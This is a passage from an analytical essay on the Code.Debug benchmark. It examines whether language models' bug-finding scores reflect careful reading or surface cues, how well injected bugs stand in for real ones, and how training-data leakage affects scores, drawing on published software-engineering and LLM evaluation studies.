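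Claude's results also changed a little on code dated after April 2024, which it was less likely to have seen in training. It named the bug type slightly more often (43.2%, up from 41.9%) and found all the faulty lines about as often (9.0%, down from 9.4%). Repairs that matched the original code exactly fell from 11.3% to 8.3%. Remembering the original code should help most with exact matches, so the developers' suggestion that leaked training data played some part is plausible.

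Newer models have superseded all the models in the two tests, so the percentages shouldn't be used to judge current models. In 2026, Daxerer and colleagues tested three models on programs of about 13 lines, and the models named the faulty line almost every time.

More recent evidence suggests that length still causes trouble. LongCodeQA consists of four-option questions about code, at lengths from 32,000 to a million tokens. It is one of the few tests that resemble Code.Debug in format and also vary the length. According to *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026), some models in LongCodeQA's original experiments got much worse beyond a certain length, while others held up better. Repairing code in one attempt from a long prompt was harder still. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) cites a 2025 test, LongSWE-bench, in which Gemini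 2.5 Pro, the best of the closed models, solved 22% of the tasks and the open models all solved fewer than 10%.

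## Whether obvious bugs test careful reading or surface cues

GPT-OSS-120B scored 86% on Code.Debug, but the score alone doesn't show how it chose its answers. It may have read the four functions and worked out which one would fail, or it may have picked the one with an odd run of symbols without working out what any of them did.

The argument that obvious bugs test careful reading is that the evidence for them is in only a few lines. In the shop package, `Tax.apply` uses `percent` once, and no line gives it a value. A model can't learn this from the readme file, the folder names or general knowledge of tax programs. It has to use a few particular lines out of 100,000 tokens. A model that answers `Tax.rate` hasn't used those lines, and because the bug is obvious, difficult code doesn't explain the mistake.

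One argument that obvious bugs don't test careful reading is that language models train by predicting the next token in existing text, which makes them very good at detecting tokens that don't belong. In the shop's broken `header`, one line ends at `date.strftime("%d %B %Y"` and the next begins with `return`. That sequence hardly ever occurs in published Python, whatever the program does. A model could therefore detect the bug without understanding the program, much as a proofreader can spot a missing quotation mark in a contract without following the terms.

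When a bug is obvious, a wrong answer is more informative than a right one, once a tester has ruled out truncation and unusable replies. A model that misses an unclosed bracket has neither read the function carefully nor reacted to the odd sequence, while a right answer could come from either, or from luck. A score near 100% would rule out luck, but it wouldn't show whether the model was reading carefully or reacting to odd sequences.

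### Does length cause the errors?

OpenBMB claims that any drop in performance comes only from length. If so, failures would be easier to interpret, but Zhang and colleagues left Code.Debug out of their length experiment. The claim also assumes that models could answer the questions in short documents.

A short version of Code.Debug might not have been easy for models at the time. In 2024, the best of the eleven models that Lee and colleagues tested missed 14% of syntax errors in documents of only 500 tokens, though the study's answer format was stricter than Code.Debug's.

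Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, list InfiniteBench among the benchmarks that neither control input length nor separate a model's basic ability from its ability with long inputs. They propose measuring the second as a relative change:

(score on long inputs − score on short inputs) / score on short inputs.

Two small models in their own test show why this matters:

| Model | Short inputs | Long inputs | Relative change |
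|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |

Qwen scores higher on long inputs only because it started higher. Its score fell much more as the text grew. Code.Debug reports only the long-input score, so a reader can't tell a model that handles length well from one that is better at Python. *ATLAS* (2026), a later long-input benchmark, uses a fixed set of lengths so that degradation is "measured rather than assumed".

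Even so, length may well be part of the cause. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short mathematics, general-knowledge and coding problems. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the original problem word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Performance also fell when the filler was only blank space, and when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler.

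The effect varied by task. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 3.1 points on the coding problems and none on a simple addition task. None of the tasks involved finding a bug, and all the inputs were far shorter than a Code.Debug package.

Still, the finding complicates the case for careful reading. A model might find `Tax.apply`, copy it out perfectly and then misjudge it because 115,000 tokens came first. This is fairly easy to check because the Code.Debug prompt asks the model to repeat the four functions. A wrong answer after accurate copies means the model misjudged the code, and an inaccurate copy means it misread the code. A model might even restore the missing bracket as it copies, which would be especially telling, because the correct version is the more predictable text.

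Du and colleagues also tried a remedy similar to the one in the Code.Debug prompt. They had the model recite the relevant text, then put the recited text and the question into a new, short prompt. This raised GPT-4o's already high scores on RULER by up to 4%. In Code.Debug, the model also recites the functions, but the whole package remains in its input, so the prompt only partly offsets the disadvantage of length.

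### Finding bugs by surprise alone

If surface cues are enough to find obvious bugs, a program with no understanding of code should be able to find them. In *Syntax Errors Just Aren't Natural*, Campbell, Hindle and Amaral (2014) built such a program to find syntax errors. It used an n-gram model, which is little more than a table of how often short runs of tokens occur in its training code. The program had no parser, looked at only 20 tokens at a time, and ranked the places in a file by how improbable their tokens were.

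They tested it on Java files in which they had deleted, inserted or replaced one random token, skipping any file that still compiled. They scored each ranking by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right place comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The averages for a model trained on version 4.0.0 of Lucene, a search library, were:

| Files tested | Deleted token | Inserted token | Replaced token |
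|---|---|---|---|
| Lucene 4.0.0, the training version | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Files added in Lucene 4.1.0 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Ant 1.8.4, another project | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

On familiar code, the program usually ranked the right place first. It could even detect a missing opening brace without access to the matching closing brace, because the nearby tokens were unusual enough.

The n-gram model did much worse on unfamiliar code, mainly because it also assigned low probability to correct names it had not seen before. An import of an unknown package could fill the top places in its ranking. A modern language model is trained on far more code, and in Code.Debug it can also learn a package's own names from the rest of the document. It has to compare only four functions, while the n-gram model had to rank every position in a file. These results make it quite plausible that a model could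 find the unclosed brackets in Code.Debug without following the code's logic.

Surprise is a weaker guide to the bugs that developers leave in working software. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, studied 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects. They measured the surprise of each line by its entropy, the average over the line's tokens of

−log₂(probability of the token, given the tokens around it).

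Each extra bit means that a typical token is half as probable. In the networking project Netty, a developer called `setSuccess` where the rest of the file used `trySuccess`. The faulty line scored 5.96 bits, so a typical token had a probability of about 1 in 62. After the fix, the line scored 1.34 bits, which raised that probability to about 1 in 2.5.

Across all ten projects, lines that developers later fixed were more surprising than other lines. For fixes that removed at most two lines, the difference was about 1.7 bits, with an effect size of 0.56. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random buggy line would be more surprising than a random clean one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When fixes of up to 30 lines were included, the effect size fell to 0.26 and that percentage fell to about 57%.

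Ray and colleagues also give an example of each kind of mistake the method makes. A developer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The copied line had low entropy because it was familiar, and the correct version's entropy was 5.75 bits higher. In another file, a correct line about logging looked suspicious because nothing like it had appeared before.

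Newer models give a better signal, but these problems remain. *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024) used entropy from code-trained language models to reorder the first six locations suggested by existing bug-finding tools, which moved the correct location up the list. But *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) points out that code with no surprising tokens can still be hard to reason about because of subtle dependencies.

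Surprise should therefore work best on the kinds of bug used in Code.Debug, and least well on a wrong tax rate of 0.25, because 0.25 is as ordinary a token as 0.20.

### Edits that leave the program's behaviour alone

A more direct test is to change how the code looks without changing what it does. A reader who understands why the program fails should still find the bug, but one who relied on surface cues may miss it.

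The N-Queens puzzle is a convenient example. The task is to place N queens on an N-by-N chessboard so that none attacks another. A program usually fills one row at a time and checks each new queen against the earlier ones. In this invented version, `cols[r]` holds the column of the queen in row `r`:

```python
def safe(cols, row, col):
    for r in range(row):
        if cols[r] == col or abs(cols[r] - col) == row + r:
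            return False
    return True
```

The fault is the plus sign in `row + r`. Two queens share a diagonal when they are as many columns apart as rows, so the expression should be `row - r`. The faulty version gives the right distance only for the queen in the first row, where `r` is zero. A reader has to know the rule for diagonals to find the bug, because the line is valid syntax and every name in it is defined.

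Suppose a model names the right line. The tester then adds a misleading comment and some dead code, which is code that can never run:

```python
def safe(cols, row, col):
    # This loop may miss the last queen
    for r in range(row):
        if cols[r] == col or abs(cols[r] - col) == row + r:
            return False
    if False:
        col = col - 1
    return True
```

The comment is false, since `range(row)` covers every earlier queen. The program's output is unchanged, and the bug is still the plus sign. A model that now picks the loop or `col = col - 1` is no longer using the reason for its first answer, if it had one.

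An experiment published in 2025 and revised in 2026 did this with about 750,000 fault-finding tasks. The researchers started from 1,307 Java and Python programs with written specifications and injected four kinds of logic fault: wrong Boolean logic, a misplaced `return`, an off-by-one error and a swapped operator. They removed cases where the specification left the location of the fault unclear. They then asked ten models to name the faulty line. Whenever a model succeeded, they edited the program and asked the same model again, with no record of its earlier answer.

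The first round was already hard. On the Python programs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet found 59% of the misplaced returns, 45% of the off-by-one errors, 33% of the swapped operators and 32% of the Boolean faults. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B found between 11% and 18% of each kind. Some of the Java figures come from very few programs. All ten scores for off-by-one errors in Java are multiples of 1/24, so Claude's 83% is probably 20 out of 24.

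After the edits, the models lost 78% of the faults they had previously found. The losses varied with the type of edit:

| Edit | Previously found faults that models found again |
|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | 29% |
| Misleading comments | 26% |
| Dead code | 20% |
| Functions in a different order (Java only) | About 17% |

In one program, a simulated car moved by the wrong amount because of a stray `- 1`. The researchers added an unreachable function for debugging sensor values, and the model identified a logging call inside it as the bug. In another program, the bug was a `return None` too early in a function called `make_tile`. Gemini 1.5 Pro found it when the program contained a little dead code but missed it after the researchers added several dead statements.

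A fault's position also mattered. Of the faults that models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last. Those shares depend partly on where the faults were, but the models' accuracy also fell towards the end of the file. But Zhang and colleagues found no consistent pattern when they compared answer positions in three InfiniteBench tasks. GPT-4 did better with early answers in one task and with late ones in another. Code.Debug wasn't among the three, though its bug locations would allow the same comparison.

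### How much of the 78% is chance?

The researchers retested only the successes, which makes some loss inevitable. A model that finds a fault once may not find it again even in an identical program. If *pᵢ* is the model's chance of finding fault *i* in a single attempt, the share of its successes that it should repeat with no edit at all is

Σ*pᵢ*² / Σ*pᵢ*.

A model that finds 30% of faults overall could have any of these patterns:

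| Chance of finding each fault | Successes repeated without any edit |
|---|---|
| 30% for every fault | 30% |
| 90% for a fifth of the faults, 15% for the rest | 60% |
| 100% for three in ten, 0% for the rest | 100% |

In the top row, the model would lose 70% of its successes even if the tester changed nothing, so most of a 78% loss would be noise. In the bottom row, the edits would cause all of the loss. Running the unedited programs a second time would show which row is closest to the truth.

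The edits certainly caused some of the damage. The researchers applied each edit at several strengths, from one copy to eight. Between the lowest and highest strengths, the share of faults that models found again fell from 43% to 29% in Python and from 16% to 9% in Java. Chance variation should affect every strength about equally, so it can't explain these drops.

However, it could explain much of the loss at the lowest strength, especially in Java, where the models lost on average about 84% of their successes after a single edit of any kind. Reordering functions in Java caused an 83% loss, which is no larger than that average, yet the researchers treat it as striking evidence that models depend on superficial features.

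A tester could reduce the noise with settings that make a model give the same answer each time, but that wouldn't in itself make the answer better. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) found that models with more consistent output did not necessarily locate more faults.

The edits may also be unfair. A comment warning that a loop misses the last queen would lead many human reviewers to check the loop first. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) found that models' surprise peaks at the same small constructs that are known to confuse programmers, so people and models may make mistakes in similar places. In the large experiment, each model also wrote its own misleading comments, names and dead code, which may have been unusually likely to mislead that model. Testing programmers on a sample of the edited programs would show how much of the loss is specific to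 models.

The ten models are also old. In Daxerer and colleagues' experiment with newer models, dead code and warning comments did almost no harm, but double negatives were harmful. Chance affects those results less, because they counted errors on faults that the models had always found in the original programs. However, those programs were much shorter than the ones in the large experiment, which averaged 250 lines. The two experiments suggest that models rely on appearances to some extent, but the 78% figure is a poor estimate of how much current models do.

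### Changes of style

Ordinary differences in coding style seem to do much less harm. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Code-SPA*, made eight kinds of change to short buggy Python functions and the tests that came with them, then asked small open models for repairs. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B repaired 64.6% of the original functions in one problem set. The results after some of the changes were:

| Change | Programs repaired |
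|---|---|
| None | 64.6% |
| Variable names replaced by single letters | 61.9% |
| Redundant statements added | 61.9% |
| Comments removed | 63.2% |
| Non-standard indentation widths | 63.5% |
| Expected test output replaced by a random value | 63.5% |

With three changes at once, four models lost between 0.6 and 6.7 points on four problem sets.

Wen and colleagues' result differs from the 78% loss partly because the two were counted differently. Wen and colleagues retested every program, so new successes could offset new failures. The earlier model with a 30% chance of finding each fault would score 30% both times if retested on every program, and so appear stable. If it were retested only on its successes, it would appear to lose 70% of them, though neither figure would measure the effect of the edits.

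These models also may not have read the buggy code closely, because they received a description of each problem and could write a new solution from scratch. In one of Wen and colleagues' comparisons, Qwen2.5-7B's solutions written from scratch passed the tests on 79.4% of problems, while its repairs of the original buggy functions passed on 75.9%. If a model ignores the code it is supposed to repair, bad formatting won't affect its score. The small effect of a random test output also fits this explanation, so repair scores that stay stable when the code's style changes are weak evidence of careful reading.

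### Six controls for Code.Debug

Nobody appears to have published any of the following six controls for Code.Debug, although researchers have run controls similar to several of them on other tests. All six could use the existing questions.

| Control | One possible result | The opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Show only the four functions and the definitions they need | Same score as with the full package: length is not the obstacle | Much higher score: length or searching causes errors |
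| Show the options without any code | About 25%: the names give nothing away | Well above 25%: names or memorized answers help |
| Add harmless but odd edits to distractors | Wrong answers stay evenly spread: the model checks whether odd code works | Wrong answers move to the edited functions: oddness attracts the model |
| Rename identifiers throughout the package | Same score: the model can follow definitions without familiar names | Lower score: it used meaningful names or remembered the package |
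| Run static checkers on the same questions | Model clearly ahead: it finds bugs that fixed rules miss | Model level or behind: its score is no evidence of more than rule-checking |
| Report each type of bug separately | Similar accuracy on all six: no sign of dependence on blatant errors | High on brackets, near 25% on loops: surface cues are the likelier explanation |

The missing short-document test would show the model only the four functions in the answer options and the definitions they rely on, since some correct functions, like `Tax.fallback`, look broken without those definitions. The tester could then add the other files back in stages, up to the full package. If a model scored 95% on the short version and 86% on the full one, length would account for nine of the 14 points it lost on the full package, and it would lose the other five even on the short version. The prompt-compression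 experiments of Upasani and colleagues and of Ji and colleagues come close to this test, but their selection step could leave out the broken function, which a short version made from the answer options would always include.

For *100-LongBench*, Yang and colleagues removed reading questions that a model could answer well without the text. Applying that filter once to Code.Debug, which has four options per question, would discard about 98 questions through lucky guesses alone. A tester could instead ask each question four times without the code, rotating the options, and set aside the questions the model answers correctly every time. Pure guessing would then remove only one or two.

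**Odd edits in distractors.** This control separates the two accounts most directly, because they predict the same answers on the ordinary questions and different answers here. In the shop package, the tester might change `Cart.total` to this:

```python
def total(self):
    zq7 = 0
    return sum(price for name, price in self.items) + zq7
```

The function still returns the right total, but `zq7` is a much stranger name than `percent`. Campbell and colleagues' n-gram model would very probably rank it above the real bug. A careful reader would see that `zq7` has a value and would not mistake it for the bug.

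Suppose the tester edits one distractor in each question and a model makes 55 mistakes. By chance, about 18 of them should fall on the edited functions. If 26 or more did, the oddness of the edited code would almost certainly be influencing the model's choices. The tester would need to confirm that each edit was harmless by running the package's tests, if it has any. The tester should also ask some programmers the same questions. Daxerer and colleagues' double negatives are the nearest published equivalent.

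The tester would rename identifiers consistently throughout the code, so that `Tax.apply` might become `C12.f3` and `percent` might become `v7`. A missing bracket would be as visible as before, but an undefined name would be harder to spot because `taxes` would no longer stand out beside `tax`. The score could fall because the names no longer carry helpful meanings or because the model can no longer rely on any memory of the published package. A second version with sensible synonyms would separate these causes, because `Levy.add_to` keeps the meaning of `Tax.apply` but wouldn't match the text that the model may have seen in training.

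**Static checkers.** These tools set the level that a model could reach without understanding a program's purpose. If the six types of bug were equally common and the tools guessed whenever they found nothing, the expected scores would be:

| Tools | Types found | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | 2 of 6 | 50% |
| Parser and linter | 4 of 6 | 75% |
| Parser, linter and type checker | 5 of 6 | 87.5% |

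The last figure is slightly above GPT-OSS-120B's 86%. It is optimistic because the real mix of types is unknown and the tools may wrongly flag code in old packages. But a simple extra rule, such as choosing the option with a `while` loop when the tools find nothing, could raise it further. Until someone runs this baseline, even the best published score can't show that a model does better than fixed rules could.

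A second baseline could use a small language model to measure how surprising each token in the package is, then choose the option that contains the most surprising one. If this baseline scored nearly as well as the large models, that would be strong evidence for the surface-cue account.

If the results were split by type of bug, each type would have about 66 questions. A score near 50% would then have a margin of about ±12 points, so only large gaps between types would mean much. The endless loops deserve the most attention, but even they have a surface cue, because a `while` loop whose counter never changes is unusual in published code. A harder question would use a loop that looks normal and fails to end only because a function it calls, elsewhere in the package, never returns the value needed to exit.

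## Whether injected bugs stand in for real ones

Released packages seldom contain unclosed brackets, and the bugs that remain tend to look different. *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2017) uses Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects with the developers' fixes. It notes that 76% of real fixes span several statements and that 30% only add missing code.

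A realistic bug in the shop package might appear when a new checkout page sends the country code "GB" instead of "UK". `Tax.rate` doesn't recognize "GB", so British customers pay 10% tax instead of 20% until the shop's accountant complains. No line of `shop/tax.py` looks wrong, and the complaint is the main clue. A developer could fix the bug by adding a case to `Tax.rate` or by correcting the checkout page. In a Code.Debug question, the fault is usually visible in the text and has one location, and the model gets no failing test or user's report.

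Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models, because they also needed more bugs than they could collect.

### Mutants and real faults

Mutants, the small edits used in mutation testing, were one substitute for real faults. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants resemble real faults, but that faults seeded by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Bugs made by hand are therefore not always easy to detect, though Code.Debug's are easy because its annotators aimed for obvious errors.

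That early evidence was thin. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) point out in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* that only one of the eight programs in the 2005 study had real faults, 38 of them in about 6,000 lines of C. Other researchers repeated the study with a different mutation tool and found only a weak relation for that program.

Just and colleagues used 357 real faults from five Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code, and about 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without the new test that exposed it. They counted the fault as coupled to a mutant if the new test also caught that mutant and the older tests had missed it, which was true of 73% of the faults. Test suites that caught more mutants were also more likely to catch the real fault, even when the comparison covered only code that both suites ran.

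Small edits did not cover the other 95 faults. Better mutation rules, such as swapping two arguments, could have covered 32 of them. No obvious rule would produce the remaining 63, and in 37 of those the developers had to change or replace an algorithm. One of the 63 was the test `u * v == 0`, a valid and reasonable-looking line meant to check whether either number is zero. The product of two large whole numbers can exceed the range the computer stores and come out as zero, so the developers changed the test to `(u == 0) || (v == 0)`.

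Pearson and colleagues studied a problem closer to Code.Debug's, whether the method that best locates artificial faults also best locates real ones. They tested seven methods that rank a program's statements by how likely each is to be faulty. Five count how often passing and failing tests run each statement. The other two, Metallaxis and MUSE, make trial edits and check how the test results change.

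The researchers made 2,995 artificial faults from 310 real ones by mutating the statements that developers had changed to fix the real faults. The two sets therefore shared the same programs, tests and places in the code. The scores below give the faulty statement's position in the ranking as a share of all statements, so lower is better. If a real fault has several faulty statements, the score uses the first one found.

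| Method | Artificial faults | Rank | Real faults | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 4.32% | 1 | 7.53% | 6 |
| Op2 | 5.03% | 2 | 4.76% | 5 |
| DStar | 5.10% | 3 | 4.04% | 1 |
| Ochiai | 5.14% | 4 | 4.05% | 2 |
| Barinel | 5.62% | 5 | 4.16% | 3 |
| Tarantula | 5.69% | 6 | 4.29% | 4 |
| MUSE | 7.81% | 7 | 20.61% | 7 |

Earlier papers had made ten claims that one of these methods beats another. Seven were confirmed on artificial faults, but none were on real faults, where four were reversed and the other six differences were too small to be reliable. The ranking on artificial faults did not predict the ranking on real ones, even among single-line faults, which most resemble mutants.

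The five counting methods did slightly better on real faults than on artificial ones, perhaps because a fault with several faulty statements offers several targets. Metallaxis and MUSE, which rely on trial edits, did worse on real faults. They had an advantage on artificial faults because they search with the same kind of edit that created them. If a mutation has turned `a + b` into `a - b`, a second mutation can turn it back, and the failing tests then pass. Almost no real fault can be undone by one such edit.

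A language model may have a similar advantage on Code.Debug, since its own prediction of a line may be close to the published original.

The two Java studies share several authors and draw on the same collection of faults, and their results are compatible. Mutants are useful for judging whether tests catch faults, but they were a poor guide to which method locates faults best. Neither study involved a language model, and all seven ranking methods need tests, so the results suggest caution about Code.Debug but don't show how well its injected bugs stand in for real ones.

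### The same edits, made by accident

Programs that learn to spot bugs by reading code are a closer comparison. Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, trained detectors for small Python mistakes such as a wrong variable or swapped arguments. They tested the detectors on randomly inserted bugs in functions from 600 PyPI packages and on 2,374 real bugs. They found the real bugs by searching the accessible repositories of all 285,000 PyPI packages and filtering the results by hand.

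They kept only real bugs that their insertion rules could also have produced. The two sets therefore contain the same kinds of edit, and the difference lies in whether a program or a person made them. Their best detector located the bugs at these rates:

| Kind of bug | Inserted at random | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 84.9% | 35.3% |
| Wrong comparison (`<` for `>`) | 83.9% | 33.7% |
| Swapped arguments | 85.0% | 33.2% |
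| Wrong Boolean operator | 71.8% | 27.6% |
| Wrong arithmetic or other binary operator | 83.0% | 27.2% |
| Wrong constant | 71.7% | 21.6% |
| Wrong assignment (`=` for `+=`) | 96.1% | 20.0% |

A different mix of bugs doesn't explain the gap. If the inserted bugs had occurred in the same proportions as the real ones, the detector would have located about 83% of them, compared with 33.5% of the real bugs. Program size probably doesn't explain it either, because the detector examines one function at a time.

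The most likely cause is selection. Allamanis and colleagues suspect that developers catch most mistakes of this kind while testing on their own machines, so only the less noticeable ones reach the project's published history. Random edits aren't filtered this way. Swapping variables at random in the shop package could produce `price.upper()`, which fails as soon as the line runs. A programmer who types the wrong variable and doesn't notice has usually picked one that doesn't make the line fail. With the bug's location known, the detector chose the right repair for 72.0% of the real bugs and 84.5% of the inserted ones, so most of the difficulty was in finding the bug.

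Inserted bugs still had some use for comparing detectors. Four ways of training the same type of detector came out in the same order on both sets:

| Training method | Inserted bugs located and repaired | Real bugs located and repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of random bugs | 62.4% | 20.0% |
| New random bugs throughout training | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| Bugs chosen by a second model to be hard | 69.6% | 24.2% |
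| The same, with harmless edits added | 70.3% | 26.4% |

The improvements differed in size between inserted and real bugs. The second method gained 7 points over the first on inserted bugs but only 1.2 on real ones. The third gained only 0.2 points over the second on inserted bugs but 3 on real ones. Allamanis and colleagues conclude that random bugs can measure relative progress "to some extent".

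### When most code is correct

A benchmark can also differ from real use in how many bugs it contains. In Code.Debug, one of the four listed functions is always broken. When Allamanis and colleagues ran their best detector on popular PyPI packages, 19 of the 1,000 warnings they report were real bugs.

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, separated this effect from that of realism. They trained a detector to recognize functions with a wrong variable, using equal numbers of correct functions and functions with random bugs. It was almost perfect on a test set made the same way. They then changed the test in two steps:

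1. They replaced the random bugs with real ones from GitHub. Recall, the share of buggy functions that the detector flagged, fell by 56%. Precision, the share of flagged functions that really were buggy, fell by only 7%.
2. They added a large amount of correct code, to match the rarity of bugs in real projects. Precision fell to 3%.

The first step measures the effect of realism and the second the effect of rarity. A calculation from another of their results shows how rarity lowers precision. Their real test set for this kind of bug had 336 buggy functions and 61,539 correct ones. A detector trained only on synthetic bugs flagged 35.4% of the buggy functions, or 119, with a precision of 3.43%, so it must have raised about 3,350 false alarms, which is 5.4% of the correct functions. On a balanced test with the same 336 buggy functions and 336 correct ones, the same detector would raise about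 18 false alarms, and its precision would be 119 / (119 + 18), or 87%.

A four-option question is even easier than a balanced test, because the model never has to decide whether there is a bug at all. To test that decision, a designer would have to add questions about code with no bugs, because making the injected bugs more realistic wouldn't test it.

He et al. also tested whether a detector learns something from real bugs that it doesn't learn from synthetic ones. They first trained it on synthetic bugs, then on a second set with a realistic share of correct code. For wrong operators, one version of the second set contained 872 real bugs, and another had synthetic bugs instead. The detector trained on the real bugs flagged 44.0% of the buggy functions in the test, with 52.3% precision. The other flagged 5.9%, with 26.9% precision.

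Part of that advantage may come from learning what developers like to change. When the researchers ran the improved operator detector on other projects and inspected 100 of its warnings, they found 6 bugs, 14 false alarms and 80 code-quality issues. Many of the code-quality issues were comparisons such as `x == None`, where Python convention prefers `x is None`. The detector had learned to flag these because some of the "real bugs" in its training data were fixes of this kind. In practice, a dataset of real bugs is a collection of changes developers made, and some of those changes are closer to cleanup than to bug fixes.

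### Language models on both kinds

*Large Language Models for Fault Localization* tested four language models on injected and real bugs. The injected bugs came from HumanEval-Java, a set of 163 short Java programs with bugs inserted by hand, and the 395 real bugs came from Defects4J. The models had to list the faulty lines, and an answer counted only if it matched the correct set exactly. Each model answered every question 13 times, and the researchers estimated the chance that at least one of ten attempts would be right.

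The four models scored between 50% and 69% on the injected bugs, but only between 3% and 6% on the real ones when given just the source code.

Realism is only one of several differences behind that drop. Real bugs more often involve several lines, which makes an exact match harder. The next table includes only files with one faulty line, and its last column shows what happened when the models also received the bug report:

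| Model | Injected, code only | Real, code only | Real, with bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0% | 10.1% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 61.6% | 10.2% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.5% | 4.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.6% | 8.1% | 27.9% |

The number of faulty lines explains little of the gap, which is about as wide for one-line bugs. Missing information explains much more, since giving a model the bug report closed between 27% and 54% of the gap, depending on the model. Models that read only the code were mostly trying to guess which of many reasonable lines someone had complained about, rather than failing to recognize a fault.

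A gap of 30 to 41 points remains even with the report, but differences in program size make it hard to interpret. The paper's token counts work out to about 340 per prompt for HumanEval-Java and 8,000 to 9,000 for Defects4J, roughly 25 times as many. A longer file has more wrong lines to choose from. Models also score low at locating inserted syntax errors in *RepoDebug*, which shows that real files can be hard even when the bugs are artificial. The remaining gap could therefore come mainly from length, mainly from the subtlety of real bugs, or from both.

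The injected bugs in HumanEval-Java are also harder than Code.Debug's. PMD, a rule-based checker for Java, found almost none of the faulty lines. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 2.6% on the injected bugs and 1.4% on the real ones, while the models scored 59% to 70% on the injected bugs. In Code.Debug, ordinary checkers could in principle catch five of its six kinds of bug. If HumanEval-Java's subtler bugs overstated performance on real ones, Code.Debug's probably overstate it more.

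Tuning a prompt on injected bugs could also mislead developers. All four models did worse on the injected bugs when told to reason step by step. On real bugs with reports, the same instruction improved DeepSeek-V3 from 11.6% to 19.1% and Qwen from 15.0% to 16.6%, while GPT-4.1 mini barely changed and Gemini got worse. A developer who chose a prompt for DeepSeek-V3 using only the injected bugs would have rejected the one that worked better on those real bugs.

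A second comparison offers much weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?*, Mhatre, Nader and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 on three groups of programs: short C++ examples of beginners' mistakes, examples of security flaws from a teaching project, and real bugs from OpenSSL, NumPy and Pandas. The models identified nearly all the beginners' mistakes but did less well on complex security flaws and large production code.

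Mhatre and colleagues gave the models more help with the real bugs. For the beginners' mistakes, they asked one general question about errors in the code. For the real bugs, they supplied parts of related files, and if a model found nothing useful, they described a failing test. In one example, the prompt named the function to examine. The models still did worse on the real bugs, which suggests that these were considerably harder. But the groups also differed in length and subject, and there were only seven beginners' examples, so the study can't show how much of the difficulty came from realism.

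The closest benchmark to Code.Debug that uses real bugs is LongCodeBench (2025), which is built from real GitHub issues and includes LongSWE-bench and LongCodeQA. The low scores on LongSWE-bench aren't comparable with those on Code.Debug, because the model has to write a working repair and isn't given a list of functions to choose from. LongCodeQA questions have four options, but they aren't about which function is broken. No published test uses both real and injected bugs in packages of 100,000 tokens while keeping the rest of the question the same.

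All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones do far better on real bugs when they have tools and a bug report. By October 2025, the leading entry on SWE-bench Verified had resolved 394 of its 500 real problems. However, the models may have seen some of the solutions in training, because most were public before then.

### Real fixes leak

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, looked for the fixes from six collections of real bugs in The Stack v2, the public code collection, which has a cutoff of September 2023:

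| Collection | Language | Fixes found in The Stack v2 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Python | 78.9% (3.2%) |
| BugsInPy | Python | 67.0% (3.3%) |
| BugSwarm | Python | 77.0% (3.5%) |
| Multi-SWE-bench | Java | 62.4% (10.8%) |
| Defects4J | Java | 71.8% (10.2%) |
| GrowingBugs | Java | 78.0% (11.6%) |

The figures in brackets are the share of bugs whose fixes were later removed or rewritten but survive in older copies of the code, not margins of error. BenchChecker misses these fixes because it judges that a model has probably seen a fix only if there are signs that the project was in the model's training data and the fix is still in the project's code just before the model's training cutoff. The Stack v2 may also have collected the older copies. For SWE-bench Verified, 3.2% is about 16 of the 500 problems. Their fixes are in The Stack v2, so they are presumably part of the 78.9%.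 The share is higher for Java, which Wu and colleagues attribute to more copying of outdated code between projects.

A fix in a public collection isn't necessarily in a model's training data, and models don't memorize everything they train on. To estimate how much prior exposure affects scores, Wu and colleagues removed the problems whose fixes were probably in a model's training data and recalculated the scores. The ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified lost between 5% and 12% of their original scores, and roughly a fifth or more on problems rated at one to four hours of work.

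These losses overstate the effect of leakage, because the problems that remained were harder on average. One-to-four-hour problems made up 8% of the full set but 14% of the 174 left for most models. The leading entry fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, but it would have scored about 77.6% if the remaining problems had the original mix of difficulty. With the same adjustment, the entry with the largest loss, which fell from 70.4% to 62.1%, would have scored about 65.1%. The figures for one-to-four-hour problems are based on only 21 or 25 problems, so a single problem changes them by at least 4 points. Code that developers later rewrote may also be harder to repair for reasons unrelated to memorization.

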